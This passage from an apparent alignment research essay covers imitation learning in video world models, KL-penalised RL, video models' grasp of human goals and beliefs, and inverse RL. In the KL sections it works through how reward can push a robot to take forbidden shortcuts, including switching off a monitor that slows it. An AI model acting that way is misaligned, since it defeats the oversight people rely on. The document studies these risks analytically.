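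Human play was also not strictly necessary. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version of Dreamer learned to find diamonds in Minecraft with a simplified way of breaking blocks. It trained from scratch without human data, so it had no human habits to lose.

### Acting out a predicted video

World action models turn prediction into action by predicting a video of the task and acting it out. In the cascaded kind, which Zhang and colleagues call "imagine-then-execute", the video generator can learn from web video while the inverse dynamics model learns from robot recordings.

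In both cascaded and joint models, the robot tries to do what the model predicts will happen. Ye and colleagues found that most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the generated video, because the robot "faithfully executes whatever trajectory the video predicts". This is close to what Byrnes describes in language models, except that the prediction has to be translated into movement. If a video model predicts that whoever clears a table will wait for the last diner, the robot could wait too, even if no objective includes a term for diners. None of these teams tested this, but it is a way that observing people could directly affect a robot's behavior, and Byrnes's river and waterfall comparison doesn't cover it.

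How much human conduct carries over from video to a robot depends on the later training. DreamZero starts from a generator trained on web video, which shows people doing all sorts of things. Ye and colleagues then adjusted its main layers on about 500 hours in which people steered the robot by remote control through homes, restaurants, shops and offices. The generator learned to predict what a robot under remote control does next. For one later test, they added 40 hours of clearing tables, with varied objects and positions, and scored the robot by the number of items it cleared. This training probably teaches a robot little about slow eaters, whatever the original generator learned from films of dinners.

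Some newer models skip the imagined video when they run. Another survey, *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), describes Fast-WAM and GigaWorld-Policy, which are trained to predict video and actions together but can then produce actions directly. Predicting video improves what these models learn but no longer gives them a plan when they act. This saves time, but a person can no longer watch the video and see that the robot is about to reach for somebody's plate.

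### Whose behaviour the agent copies

Only some of the people recorded in these systems' training data serve as models for the agent's actions. In SWAM, by Zhou and colleagues, roughly 21,900 hours of the recordings are general or first-person video without usable action records, and these train only the part that predicts video. Another 15,285 hours show people handling objects with handheld grippers that record the movement, and 9,836 hours come from robot recordings. About three-fifths of the hours with action records therefore come from people using their own arms. Because these people were collecting robot data, they may have been tidier and less sociable than they are at home.

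Latent actions make it harder to say whom an agent copies, because each learned code has to account for whatever changed between two video frames. If a child runs past while a cook stirs a pot, one code may have to cover both movements. Footage from the cook's own viewpoint reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When designers map the codes onto a particular robot, the agent also picks up habits from the robot's operators.

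Many RL algorithms also limit how much an agent's policy can change in a single update by comparing it with the policy from just before. Baker and colleagues used such a limit alongside the penalty for departing from human play. Limiting each update makes training more stable, but it doesn't keep an agent near human behaviour, because thousands of small changes can add up to a large one. The meaning of a reported KL penalty therefore depends on which policy the agent is being compared with.

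### How long a copied habit lasts under reward

Suppose that an agent has copied human behaviour and that its developers now reward it for results. Call the copied policy $\pi_0$, the reward for a piece of behaviour $r(y)$, and the weight of the penalty $L$. RL with a penalty for leaving $\pi_0$ then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; L \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

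The second sum is the KL divergence of the new policy from the copied one. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/L}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/L},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = L \log \big(Z \pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$. Putting this into $J$ cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = L \log Z \;-\; L \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

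The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second is again a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the copied policy multiplied by $e^{r/L}$ and rescaled.

The result is old, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed why it matters for language models. The paper treats it as an update in which the copied policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence. The proof above follows the version in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which covers whole sequences of an agent's states. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same optimum for both rewards based on human preferences and rewards from checkable answers.

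For a choice between a shortcut and the normal way of doing things, the formula reduces to

$$\frac{p^*}{1 - p^*} = \frac{p}{1 - p}\; e^{\Delta/L},$$

where $p$ is the copied probability of the shortcut, $p^*$ its probability after training, and $\Delta$ the extra reward it earns. Say the shortcut is taking a plate from someone who is still eating, and the people whom the agent copied did this once in a thousand dinners. At an advantage of $3L$ the odds grow by a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$, and the probability rises to about 2%. At $7L$ the factor is about 1,100, and the robot takes the plate slightly more often than not.

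| Extra reward for the shortcut | Copied probability one in a million | Copied probability 0.1% | Copied probability 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 50% |
| $3L$ | 0.002% | 2.0% | 95.3% |
| $7L$ | 0.11% | 52.3% | 99.9% |
| $10L$ | 2.2% | 95.7% | over 99.99% |

The right-hand column describes an agent with no leaning either way, such as one that never copied anybody and finds both actions equally easy. At $3L$ it takes the plate 95% of the time, while the agent that copied people takes it only 2% of the time. So a human prior makes a large difference when the reward for misconduct is moderate, but by $10L$ the difference has nearly disappeared if the copied probability is 0.1%. Each tenfold drop in that probability raises the reward needed to overcome it by only about $2.3L$, and the reward for a shortcut has no natural limit.

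The same trade-off holds for whole sequences of actions, with the total reward of the sequence in place of $r$, as in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025). A forbidden act, such as switching off a monitor that slows the robot down, might have a copied probability of 0.1% but then earn an extra $0.1L$ at each of the next 100 steps. The advantage would come to $10L$, and the act would become the usual choice. A series of unusual acts is harder to learn because their small probabilities multiply.

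The formula penalizes rare acts in the same way whether they are rare because they are wrong or because they are clever. If people hardly ever carry six plates at once and hardly ever snatch one from a diner, the penalty discourages both equally. Developers who reduce $L$ to get superhuman skill also reduce the protection against rare misconduct. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whatever earns the most reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

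Designers can protect a norm more firmly by setting the prior probability of breaking it to zero, since no finite reward can then raise that probability. For a chatbot that must never curse, Korbak and colleagues suggest giving zero probability to any text with a curse word and keeping the relative probabilities of all other text the same. This requires a test that recognises the forbidden act, which is easier to write for curse words than for bad table manners.

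### Where real training departs from the formula

The order of the two policies inside the KL term matters a lot. The derivation penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0)$, but Baker and colleagues used $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0, \pi)$. Their version heavily penalises the agent for abandoning what players often did, as preventing forgetting requires, but only lightly penalises it for adding something players almost never did. With that penalty, the solution to the two-option case is $\pi(y) = L\pi_0(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. An advantage of $3L$ now raises the probability of the 0.1% shortcut to about 67%, rather than 2%. For Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues chose the order used in the derivation because it constrains the agent better. Their algorithm also uses only the sign of an action's advantage, so a shortcut with a huge advantage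 gets no stronger a push than one with a slight advantage. The table therefore describes Dreamer 4 only loosely.

Training may also stop long before it reaches the best policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with simply stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Byrnes notes that training on human feedback uses far less computing power than pretraining, and that RL on checkable answers uses more than human-feedback training but mostly to generate attempts, with relatively few changes to the weights. This is one of his reasons for thinking that post-training mostly selects among existing habits, though he says this might stop being true if developers scale up RL enough.

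RL can only strengthen behavior the agent actually tries, which helps protect against it learning very rare misconduct. Baker and colleagues' first agent never learned to smelt iron, probably because the copied policy almost never did it even with the materials in hand. In a run of 1.3 million episodes, a shortcut with a probability of 0.1% per episode would come up about 1,300 times, which is plenty to learn from, while one with a probability of one in a billion would probably never come up. A planner that searches inside a world model loses this protection unless it draws its candidate plans from the copied policy, because it can evaluate plans that no person would think of just as easily as it evaluates ordinary ones.

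### Which systems imitate and which only model people

| System | How it chooses actions | Whose behaviour it copies | What keeps it there under reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained language model | Imitates in output space | Writers | Limited post-training, sometimes a KL penalty |
| Video PreTraining (Baker and colleagues) | Imitates in output space, after another model infers the actions | Minecraft players online | A penalty that fades |
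| Dreamer 4 (Hafner and colleagues) | Mixes imitation with RL in a world model | Hired players | A fixed penalty |
| DreamZero and SWAM | Mix predicted video with copied actions | People in web video, robot operators and, for SWAM, people with handheld grippers | They learn from recordings, without RL |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Models its surroundings and plans towards a picture | Nobody | Does not arise, as only the goal picture steers it |
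| Dreamer (2023) | RL from scratch | Nobody | Nothing |

Policies that copy inferred actions therefore belong in the same group as language models, even though they are not trained on text, while planners like V-JEPA 2-AC belong with agents that learn from reward alone. World action models are the hardest to classify because some of their behaviour comes from a prediction about the world, and it is unclear whether that prediction reflects what a considerate person would do or only what a robot arm usually does next.

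An agent that doesn't imitate people can still use what it has learned about them if engineers add a term for people to its objective function. Engineers can only do this if the video model represents what the people it sees are trying to do, and if they can find that representation.

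## Whether video models represent people's goals and intentions

Some alignment researchers expect any model that predicts human surroundings well to develop concepts of people's intentions, such as whether a diner means to keep eating, whatever data it learns from. If they are right, an agent trained on little text would already have the concepts it needs, and its designers would only have to connect them to its behaviour.

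### Why a good predictor might end up with human concepts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth developed this argument in a series of posts about what he calls natural abstractions. A balloon holds an enormous number of gas molecules, but almost nothing outside the balloon depends on where each one is. What matters at a distance is the temperature, the pressure and the volume. If $X$ is the full state of a system and $Y$ is something far away from it, a summary $F(X)$ keeps everything that matters when

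$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid F(X)).$$

Wentworth expects people and machines to find many of the same summaries of the world, because they face the same world with limited computing power. A person's goals can serve as such a summary. Nobody could predict a diner's next half hour from the state of her muscle fibres, but someone who knows that she is hungry and intends to finish her meal can predict much of it.

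In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth applied the idea to human values. He argued that a good predictor could have a concept of them even though evolution produced them as a messy pile of drives, since any good predictor would have a concept of trees, which are also biologically messy. Even so, he put the chance that AI development on its current path would produce aligned systems at only about 10%. A powerful enough learner might simulate people in such detail that it needed no concept of their values. Later training also has to tie behaviour to the right concept, and something correlated with it, such as a rater's approval, may fit the training data equally well.

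The argument is stronger for goals than for values in general. What a diner plans to do in the next ten minutes affects what a camera will see, so representing that plan helps a model predict the video. Her views on how to divide an inheritance rarely affect what the camera sees.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that models trained on different data come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. The researchers fed pictures to vision models and their captions to language models, then checked how often the two kinds of model had the same nearest neighbours for an item. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1. The paper leaves open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement. The test also favours things that both pictures and captions record,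 such as dogs and beaches. Intentions are a harder case, because people name them in words and a camera records only their effects.

### What would count as representing a goal

Suppose a video shows a man walking towards a fridge that contains milk and juice. The video model might represent his goal in the sense that a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal features, can predict which drink he wants. But as Punzo and colleagues caution in their work on physics, a probe measures what someone can extract from the features, and the model may not use that information.

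The model's own predictions would be better evidence if they depended on the goal. If the milk and the juice swapped shelves, a model that represented the man as wanting milk would predict a reach to the milk's new shelf, while one that had learned only the path of his arm would predict a reach to the old shelf.

The hardest case for a video model is predicting the actions of a person with a false belief. If someone moves the milk while a man is out, he will reach for the shelf where it used to be. A model that predicts this represents where he believes the milk is separately from where it actually is.

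These abilities matter for different parts of a robot. Engineers could turn a working probe into a term in the robot's objective, even if the model never used the information. A planner needs predictions that depend on people's goals, or it will misjudge what the diner does after the robot moves her glass. A care robot also needs to represent people's beliefs, since a patient who wrongly thinks she has taken her pills behaves differently from one who knows she hasn't taken them.

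### What researchers can read out of a video model

V-JEPA 2 passes an easy version of the probe test. The V-JEPA 2 paper shows that a classifier trained on the model's frozen features can often predict a cook's next action a second ahead. But the next action is usually visible in the movement that leads up to it, and it is much narrower than a goal.

Garcia and Isik (2026), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, tested something closer to how people see each other. They showed 245 participants three clips at a time from a set of 250 three-second clips of two people doing everyday things together, and asked them to focus on what the people were doing and pick the odd one out. Garcia and Isik used the 49,484 resulting choices to work out how often people group any two clips together.

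They then checked whether the models group the clips in the same way. Each model turns a clip $i$ into a list of numbers $z_i$, scaled to length 1, and the distance between two clips is

$$d(i,j) = 1 - \langle z_i, z_j \rangle,$$

which is small when the lists point in similar directions. The score, $R^2$, is the square of the rank correlation between the model's distances and the people's, over pairs from 50 clips held back for testing. For comparison, the team gave sentence models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers, captions that other people had written for the clips. People are not perfectly consistent, and from random halves of the judgements the team estimated a ceiling of 0.213.

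| Model | What it learned from | $R^2$ | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best sentence model, reading captions | Text | 0.134 | 63% |
| CLIP, an image model | Pictures with captions | 0.127 | 59% |
| X3D-M, the best video model | Video with action labels | 0.124 | 58% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mainly video | 0.086 | 40% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Mainly video | 0.058 | 27% |
| V-JEPA 2, adjusted to human judgements | Video, then odd-one-out choices | 0.172 | 81% |
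| V-JEPA 2.1, adjusted to human judgements | Video, then odd-one-out choices | 0.165 | 77% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, adjusted to the sentence model | Video, then distances between captions | 0.123 | 58% |

Garcia and Isik found that no video model matched people as well as a model that read captions and never saw the clips, but the gap is small. On the odd-one-out task, the best sentence model agreed with people 70.4% of the time and X3D-M 68.5%, compared with 33% for guessing. That is a difference of seven out of 368 test judgements. Only one of the sentence models beat X3D-M, and the middle of the range was about the same for both kinds, at roughly 0.086 for sentence models and 0.088 for video models. The estimates are also imprecise. Resampling the test pairs gave the adjusted V-JEPA 2.1 a 95% interval from 0.109 to 0.216, which includes the scores of the best unadjusted models of every kind.

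For agents trained on little text, the low scores of the V-JEPA models matter more than the comparison between captions and video. The four video models that learned by filling in missing parts of clips scored between 0.05 and 0.09. The eight others, which learned to sort clips into action categories such as dancing or cooking, scored between 0.085 and 0.124. People chose and named those categories, so even the best video models had some help from language. The comparison between these two groups is limited because the models also differ in size and design, and the two V-JEPA models Garcia and Isik used were fairly small, with about 300 million and 86 million weights.

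The captions have an advantage because a person watched each clip, decided what was going on and wrote it down. If a caption mentions friends boxing for fun, that person has already told play from anger, and the sentence model only has to place play fighting closer to a game than to an assault. The comparison is therefore between a video model and a text model that works from a human viewer's conclusions.

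#### What a small amount of human judgement adds

Garcia and Isik next adjusted the video models to fit people's choices, changing fewer than 2% of the weights. For clips $i$ and $j$ that people grouped together and a clip $k$ that they left out, training reduces

$$\max\{0,\; d(i,j) - d(i,k) + 0.2\},$$

which is zero once the odd clip is further away than its companion by a margin of 0.2. A second term, applied six times in each pass through the data, pushes the whole pattern of distances towards the human one. After training on 24,096 choices about the other 200 clips, V-JEPA 2 rose to 0.172 on the 50 clips it had not seen.

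The team also trained V-JEPA 2.1 to match the best sentence model's distances instead of people's. It then scored 0.123, against 0.165 with human choices, and Garcia and Isik conclude that human judgements contain visual information that captions lack. That seems right, but the comparison favours the human data a little, because the sentence model itself scored only 0.134, while the human choices came from the same task used in the test. VideoMAE, which learns by reconstructing pixels, reached only 0.124 with human choices, about the same as V-JEPA 2.1 did with the sentence model's distances.

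They describe social perception as latent in video models, meaning that the information is there and a little supervision makes it usable. The best support comes from a test on cartoons in which two geometric shapes help, ignore or obstruct each other. A probe on V-JEPA 2.1's original features sorted these into friendly, neutral and hostile with 55% accuracy, where chance is 33%. After the adjustment to human choices about real people, the same kind of probe reached 81%, close to the 83% agreement among people. The adjustment didn't involve geometric shapes, so it must have brought out something fairly general. But the probe learned from 400 labelled cartoons, so this shows only what a classifier can extract.

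Similarity judgements do not test goal inference directly. A participant who sees three-second clips of people carrying boxes may group them together without considering whether the people are moving house or stealing. All the participants were recruited through one American university and their average age was 19.5, so their judgements may differ from those of older people or people elsewhere.

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark on the same clips, used people's ratings instead of groupings. It fitted a linear formula to predict the ratings from the features of each of more than 350 image, video and language models. For physical ratings, such as how far apart two people stand, the best model was always an image model. For every rating of actions and social content, including whether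 the people were acting jointly and how pleasant the scene was, the best was a language model reading captions.

The details weaken this result in much the same way. The benchmark had 348 image models but only 8 video models, and the video models the team named did not include any from the V-JEPA family. Caption writers had to describe "the actions and interactions of the people", so their sentences focused on what the raters were judging. Language and vision models did not differ significantly on average on whether two people were communicating, although captions often contain words such as "talking". Shuffling the words of a caption made little difference for most ratings, so the language models' success came largely from the caption writers' choice of words.

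Garcia and colleagues also used the models to predict brain activity in people who watched the clips. No language model was the best predictor for any brain region, and video models did best in several regions that respond to movement and bodies. People evidently notice a good deal about others that a one-sentence caption leaves out, and video models capture some of it. But "acting jointly" and "pleasant" are not goals, so although these studies show that probes can recover something about social relations from video features, they do not show that the models represent what a particular person is trying to achieve.

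### Whether predictions depend on goals

Developmental psychologists study infants' expectations by showing an infant a normal event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and timing how long the infant looks at each. Garrido and colleagues adapted this method for their physics tests of V-JEPA, measuring prediction error instead of looking time.

V-JEPA models scored 85.7% on object permanence, the principle that hidden things continue to exist, in one benchmark, compared with 51.4% for untrained networks of the same design. They showed no significant gain for colour constancy, solidity or collisions on a second benchmark, or for gravity or solidity on a third. Even a model trained on only 128 hours of video beat chance.

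Later work has made the method look less reliable. *IntPhys 2* (2025) plots V-JEPA's prediction error frame by frame in a scene where a ball goes behind a screen. When the ball should have reappeared, the error was no higher in the impossible clips than in the possible ones, probably because the model would have had to look back almost 200 frames. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) finds that several V-JEPA models produce similar error curves for the possible and impossible versions of a scene, so a score based on the average error is very sensitive to noise. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) adds that an average cannot show whether the error rose because of the violation or because of some other difference in the picture. V-JEPA has learned something about objects from video alone, but the benchmark scores do not show how much.

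The same method can test expectations about people. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, infants aged five and nine months repeatedly saw a hand reach for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. The toys then swapped places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, for the bear, than when it reached in a new direction for the ball. They seem to have expected the hand to keep reaching for the same goal.

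*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned this and similar experiments into a test for machines. Simple shapes move around a flat grid seen from above. The model is shown eight short episodes, then an expected and an unexpected ending. In the preference task, one shape goes to the same object in every episode. In the unexpected ending, it follows its old path, which now leads to the other object, so a model that has learned only the route should get the answer wrong. Other tasks test whether the model recognizes that a second agent may have different preferences, that an agent fetches a key only when a barrier blocks its way, and that an agent takes the shortest path.

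Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks, and Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) compared those results with their own model's in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Network that predicts video | Best of the three networks | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers one object | 47.6% | 48.3% | 99.7% |
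| Different agents have different preferences | 50.3% | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| The agent uses a key only as a means | 79.9% | 79.9% | 98.5% |
| The agent moves efficiently | 83.1% | 88.8% | 96.0% |

The networks learned how shapes usually move but not what each shape wanted. One scored 26.3% on preferences, well below chance, presumably because it predicted that the shape would return to the old place.

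The Bayesian model succeeds because its designers built goals into it. It assumes that an agent with goal $g$ in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}},$$

where $Q_g(s,a)$ is high when the action leads cheaply to the goal and $\beta$ measures how efficient the agent is. Watching a few episodes lets the model work backwards by Bayes' rule to the goals and the value of $\beta$ that best explain the movements. It also received the exact position of every shape, not pictures. The result shows that a concept of goals is enough to solve the task, and leaves open whether a learner would find that concept by watching video.

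V-JEPA's 98% on its best physics benchmark and the networks' 48% are not a fair comparison, so they don't show that video teaches physics but not psychology. The networks were small systems from 2021 that learned from the benchmark's own animations, while V-JEPA is much larger and learned from millions of natural clips. Garrido and colleagues did not test V-JEPA on goals. Other researchers have since applied video transformers, the type of network V-JEPA uses, to these questions about goals and preferences, and have built an infant-inspired test that adds belief and intention. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) lists both among its references. But a transformer trained on animated shapes still differs from a large model trained on video of people.

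The infants are some evidence for Wentworth's view, since they follow other people's goals long before they can read or speak. How they do it is disputed. According to the core knowledge hypothesis, which Garrido and colleagues set out to challenge for physics, evolution equips infants with systems for reasoning about objects, space, number and agents. If the hypothesis holds for agents, infants' success is weak evidence of what a network without such systems would learn from the same scenes.

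#### Generators that have to continue a social scene

Video generators offer another test, because a generated video is in effect a prediction of what will happen. *SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses fifteen classic experiments from developmental and social psychology, chosen from thirty because they fit into a clip of five to ten seconds. Each experiment has nine prompts, 135 in all, that describe a scene but leave out its outcome and any words for thoughts or feelings. In one, a woman repeatedly fails to reach a pen under a table while a boy watches nearby. Most people would expect the boy to help.

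A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged each video on five yes-or-no points. Sora 2 Pro scored 79.6% overall, Veo 3.1 scored 72.4%, and the best open model, Wan 2.2, scored 48.3%. Sora and Veo both got full marks on scenes where a bystander might comfort someone in distress. They did worse on personal space, where Sora scored 65.0% and Veo 45.0%. In a typical failure, a woman's gaze should have led a man to a drawer, but the video showed the two of them chatting, which looked natural but missed the point of the scene.

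Two of the five points behind these percentages are for following the prompt and looking plausible, so a clip can score 40% without any correct social inference. When ten people scored a sample of 160 clips, they were stricter than the automatic judge on the points for social reasoning. But Sora and Veo did no worse when Peng and colleagues removed helpful cues, such as gestures and glances, from the prompts. Sora scored 73.8% with the cues and 79.4% without them, so its success cannot come entirely from copying them from the prompt.

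This is the best evidence here that a model's predictions can depend on people's goals. However, the models take written instructions and learned from captioned footage, so they are not examples of models trained with little text. A system trained on many descriptions of people helping each other may have learned from the text that a boy beside a struggling woman usually helps. SVBench also leaves the classic tests of mistaken belief out of its main results because they take too long to show in a short clip.

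### Whether predictions follow beliefs or facts

*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested beliefs directly. It gave eleven video generators a still image and a sentence about what the person in it perceives, believes or wants, without mentioning an action. If a man believes that an object is in a box, and the image shows that the box is empty, the video should still show him opening it. The 744 prompts form 372 pairs. Both prompts in a pair use the same image and differ only in the person's state of mind, such as a true or a false belief, to catch models that always generate the most likely action for the image.

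The videos looked good, with average visual quality scores between 3.8 and 4.4 out of 5, but the person in them often did not do what the mental state implied. Veo 3.1 did best, showing the implied behavior in 59.5% of its videos, followed by Kling with 47.2% and Wan 2.6 with 39.0%. The weakest model got 11.9%. Li and colleagues call the characteristic error "Omniscient Bias", in which the generated person acts as if he could see everything the camera sees.

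Each prompt has two candidate actions, and a video that shows neither counts as a failure, so a model that acted at random would score below 50%. The 59.5% score is therefore more than 9.5 points above chance. The judge was again a Gemini model, which agreed with a panel of ten people on 92% of the 100 videos they checked.

Li and colleagues report that Wan 2.6 got both prompts in a pair right 51.1% of the time, which is impossible if the model got only 39.0% of all prompts right. The pair results must cover only some of the prompts, perhaps those where the video showed a relevant action, so they can't serve as an overall success rate. It is also unclear how far the omniscient error is specific to beliefs. Veo scored 58.3% on prompts about belief, 58.6% on perception and 61.6% on desire, and a general difficulty in turning a state of mind into an action would produce similar scores.

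MindWorldBench's prompts state in words what a person believes. A household robot has to infer this, for example from seeing that someone left the room before a box was emptied. The benchmark therefore tests only whether a model can use a belief it has been given. The models tested had language to help them, and the best still failed on two in five prompts.

### The experiment that is missing

| Study | Models | Human words involved | What the results show |
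|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and Isik | V-JEPA and other encoders | Action labels for some models, none for V-JEPA | A probe can read social relations |
| Garcia and colleagues | Image, video and language models | Varies | A linear formula can recover some social ratings |
| Garrido and colleagues | V-JEPA | None | Predictions depend on some physical rules |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Small networks from 2021 | None | Predictions do not follow an agent's preferences |
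| Peng and colleagues | Text-to-video generators | Captions and prompts | Predictions often fit people's goals |
| Li and colleagues | Image-to-video generators | Captions, and the belief itself in the prompt | Predictions often ignore what a person believes |

None of these studies tests whether the predictions of a large model trained on natural video without text follow a person's goals or beliefs. Such a test would not require training a new model. Someone would have to film a woman putting a cup in the left-hand cupboard and another person then moving it to the right-hand one. In one version she watches the move, and in the other she is out of the room. Each version has two endings, one where she opens the left cupboard and one where she opens the right.

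If $e_L$ and $e_R$ are the model's prediction errors at the moment when she opens the left and the right cupboard, the quantity of interest is

$$D = (e_R - e_L)_{\text{absent}} - (e_R - e_L)_{\text{watching}}.$$

$D$ would be zero for a model that predicts from where the cup really is, because it would favour the right-hand cupboard equally in both versions. $D$ would also be zero for a model that simply finds one cupboard easier to predict. It is positive only if the woman's absence makes the left-hand cupboard more expected, as it should if the model keeps track of what she knows. A simpler version, in which the cupboards are swapped while she watches, would involve no false belief and so test for goals alone.

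The film should be short, since V-JEPA lost track of a ball hidden for about 200 frames in the physics tests. The experimenters should measure the model's prediction error when the woman reaches, rather than average it over the clip. Her absence also changes what the film shows, so they would need a control in which she leaves and returns before anyone touches the cup.

A positive result would not show how the model made its prediction. To find out, researchers could use a probe to find the feature that appears to represent the woman's belief, change it, and see whether the model now predicts that she will reach for the other cupboard. Researchers have done something similar in language models, changing a model's behavior by turning a persona feature up or down.

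An engineer who wants the robot's objective to include what the diner intends cannot yet count on a video model to represent that intention without extra training. Garcia and Isik's training set contained 24,096 human choices, which suggests that the extra human data could be modest, at least for telling friendly scenes from hostile ones. No one has tested whether the same amount would teach a model to recognise that a diner who pauses means to go on eating, and the people making the choices would need to see films of diners pausing.

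## What observed behaviour can and cannot show about human norms

A video model might know that a diner means to finish her meal without knowing that it is rude to take her plate. A norm is a shared expectation about what people ought to do, which others uphold through approval or sanction. A camera records only what people do. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without some further assumption. Researchers who try to infer people's aims from their behaviour have run into the same problem, and they can say fairly precisely where the inference fails.

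### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse RL looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas RL finds behaviour that earns a given reward. Inverse RL is a tempting way to get values out of video because a reward can carry over to a new kitchen or a different robot body, while copied movements often can't.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit a given behaviour. Suppose that the world has a limited number of states, that the person gets a reward $R(s)$ in each state $s$, and that later rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Number the actions so that the person takes action 1 in every state, and let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities with which action $a$ leads from one state to another. The long-run value of behaving as the person does is then

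$$V = R + \gamma P_1 V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_1)^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The behaviour is optimal if no other action would lead to better states on average:

$$(P_1 - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_1)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

These inequalities constrain $R$ but don't determine it. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because any behaviour is optimal for someone who doesn't care about anything.

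Suppose a waiter always leaves a diner's plate until she has finished. In a simplified model, waiting leads to a state in which she stays content, and taking the plate early leads to one in which she stays annoyed. The condition then reduces to $R(\text{content}) \ge R(\text{annoyed})$. It holds for a waiter who would be ashamed to upset her, one thinking of his tip, and one who is indifferent and waits out of habit.

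Watching the same person in more situations helps. If the waiter is just as patient with customers who never tip, the tip becomes a worse explanation. Some randomness in people's choices helps too, provided that it takes a known form. Suppose a person chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's long-run value to them. The frequencies then reveal how much they care, since

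$$\log \frac{p(\text{wait})}{p(\text{take})} = Q(\text{wait}) - Q(\text{take}).$$

If people choose well apart from random slips, and the log odds of each choice equal the gap in value between the options, then someone who waits 19 times out of 20 has a gap of $\log 19$, or about 2.9. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, showed that the behaviour of such agents in sufficiently different environments can determine their reward up to a constant. But people also make the same mistakes again and again, so even a million hours of varied video might not be enough to determine theirs.

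### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and blind spots. An observer sees at most the policy $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward is then compatible with any behaviour, because some planner will produce that behaviour from that reward, even if it does so by ignoring the reward.

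The usual way to choose between explanations of behaviour is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity ($K$), the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. An example shows why this fails. A nurse washes her hands before every patient for the first ten hours of a shift and then stops. At least four explanations fit her behaviour.

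| What she wants | How she chooses | What a program needs besides her behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She ignores any reward | One line: ignore the reward |
| To do exactly what she does | She takes whatever earns most at that moment | One line: take the maximum |
| Patients without infections | She plans well, but forgets when she is tired | An account of how tiredness affects her |
| Patients with infections | She plans badly, in exactly the reverse way | The same account, with both signs flipped |

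The third explanation is the one most people would give. The first two are shorter, and the fourth is hardly any longer. In general, for every planner and reward that produce the behaviour $\pi$,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_2,$$

where $p_\pi$ is the planner that ignores its reward, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The first step holds because a program for the behaviour needs only one more instruction to become that planner. The second holds because anybody who has $p$ and $R$ can compute $\pi$ by running one on the other. An empty explanation is therefore always close to the simplest one available.

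The choice of explanation affects how a robot would try to help the nurse. Under the second, it would leave her alone because she is already getting what she wants. Under the third, it would remind her to wash in the eleventh hour. Under the fourth, it would hide the soap in the morning.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the empty ones. They argue that human biases are full of detail that the explanation would have to include. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay, and which seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their notion of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right answer was the shortest. The result applies to a learner guided only by simplicity. Engineers normally assume that people are rational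 with some noise, which works well enough for driving a car. A learner that made this assumption about the nurse would conclude that she stops caring about infection at the same hour every day.

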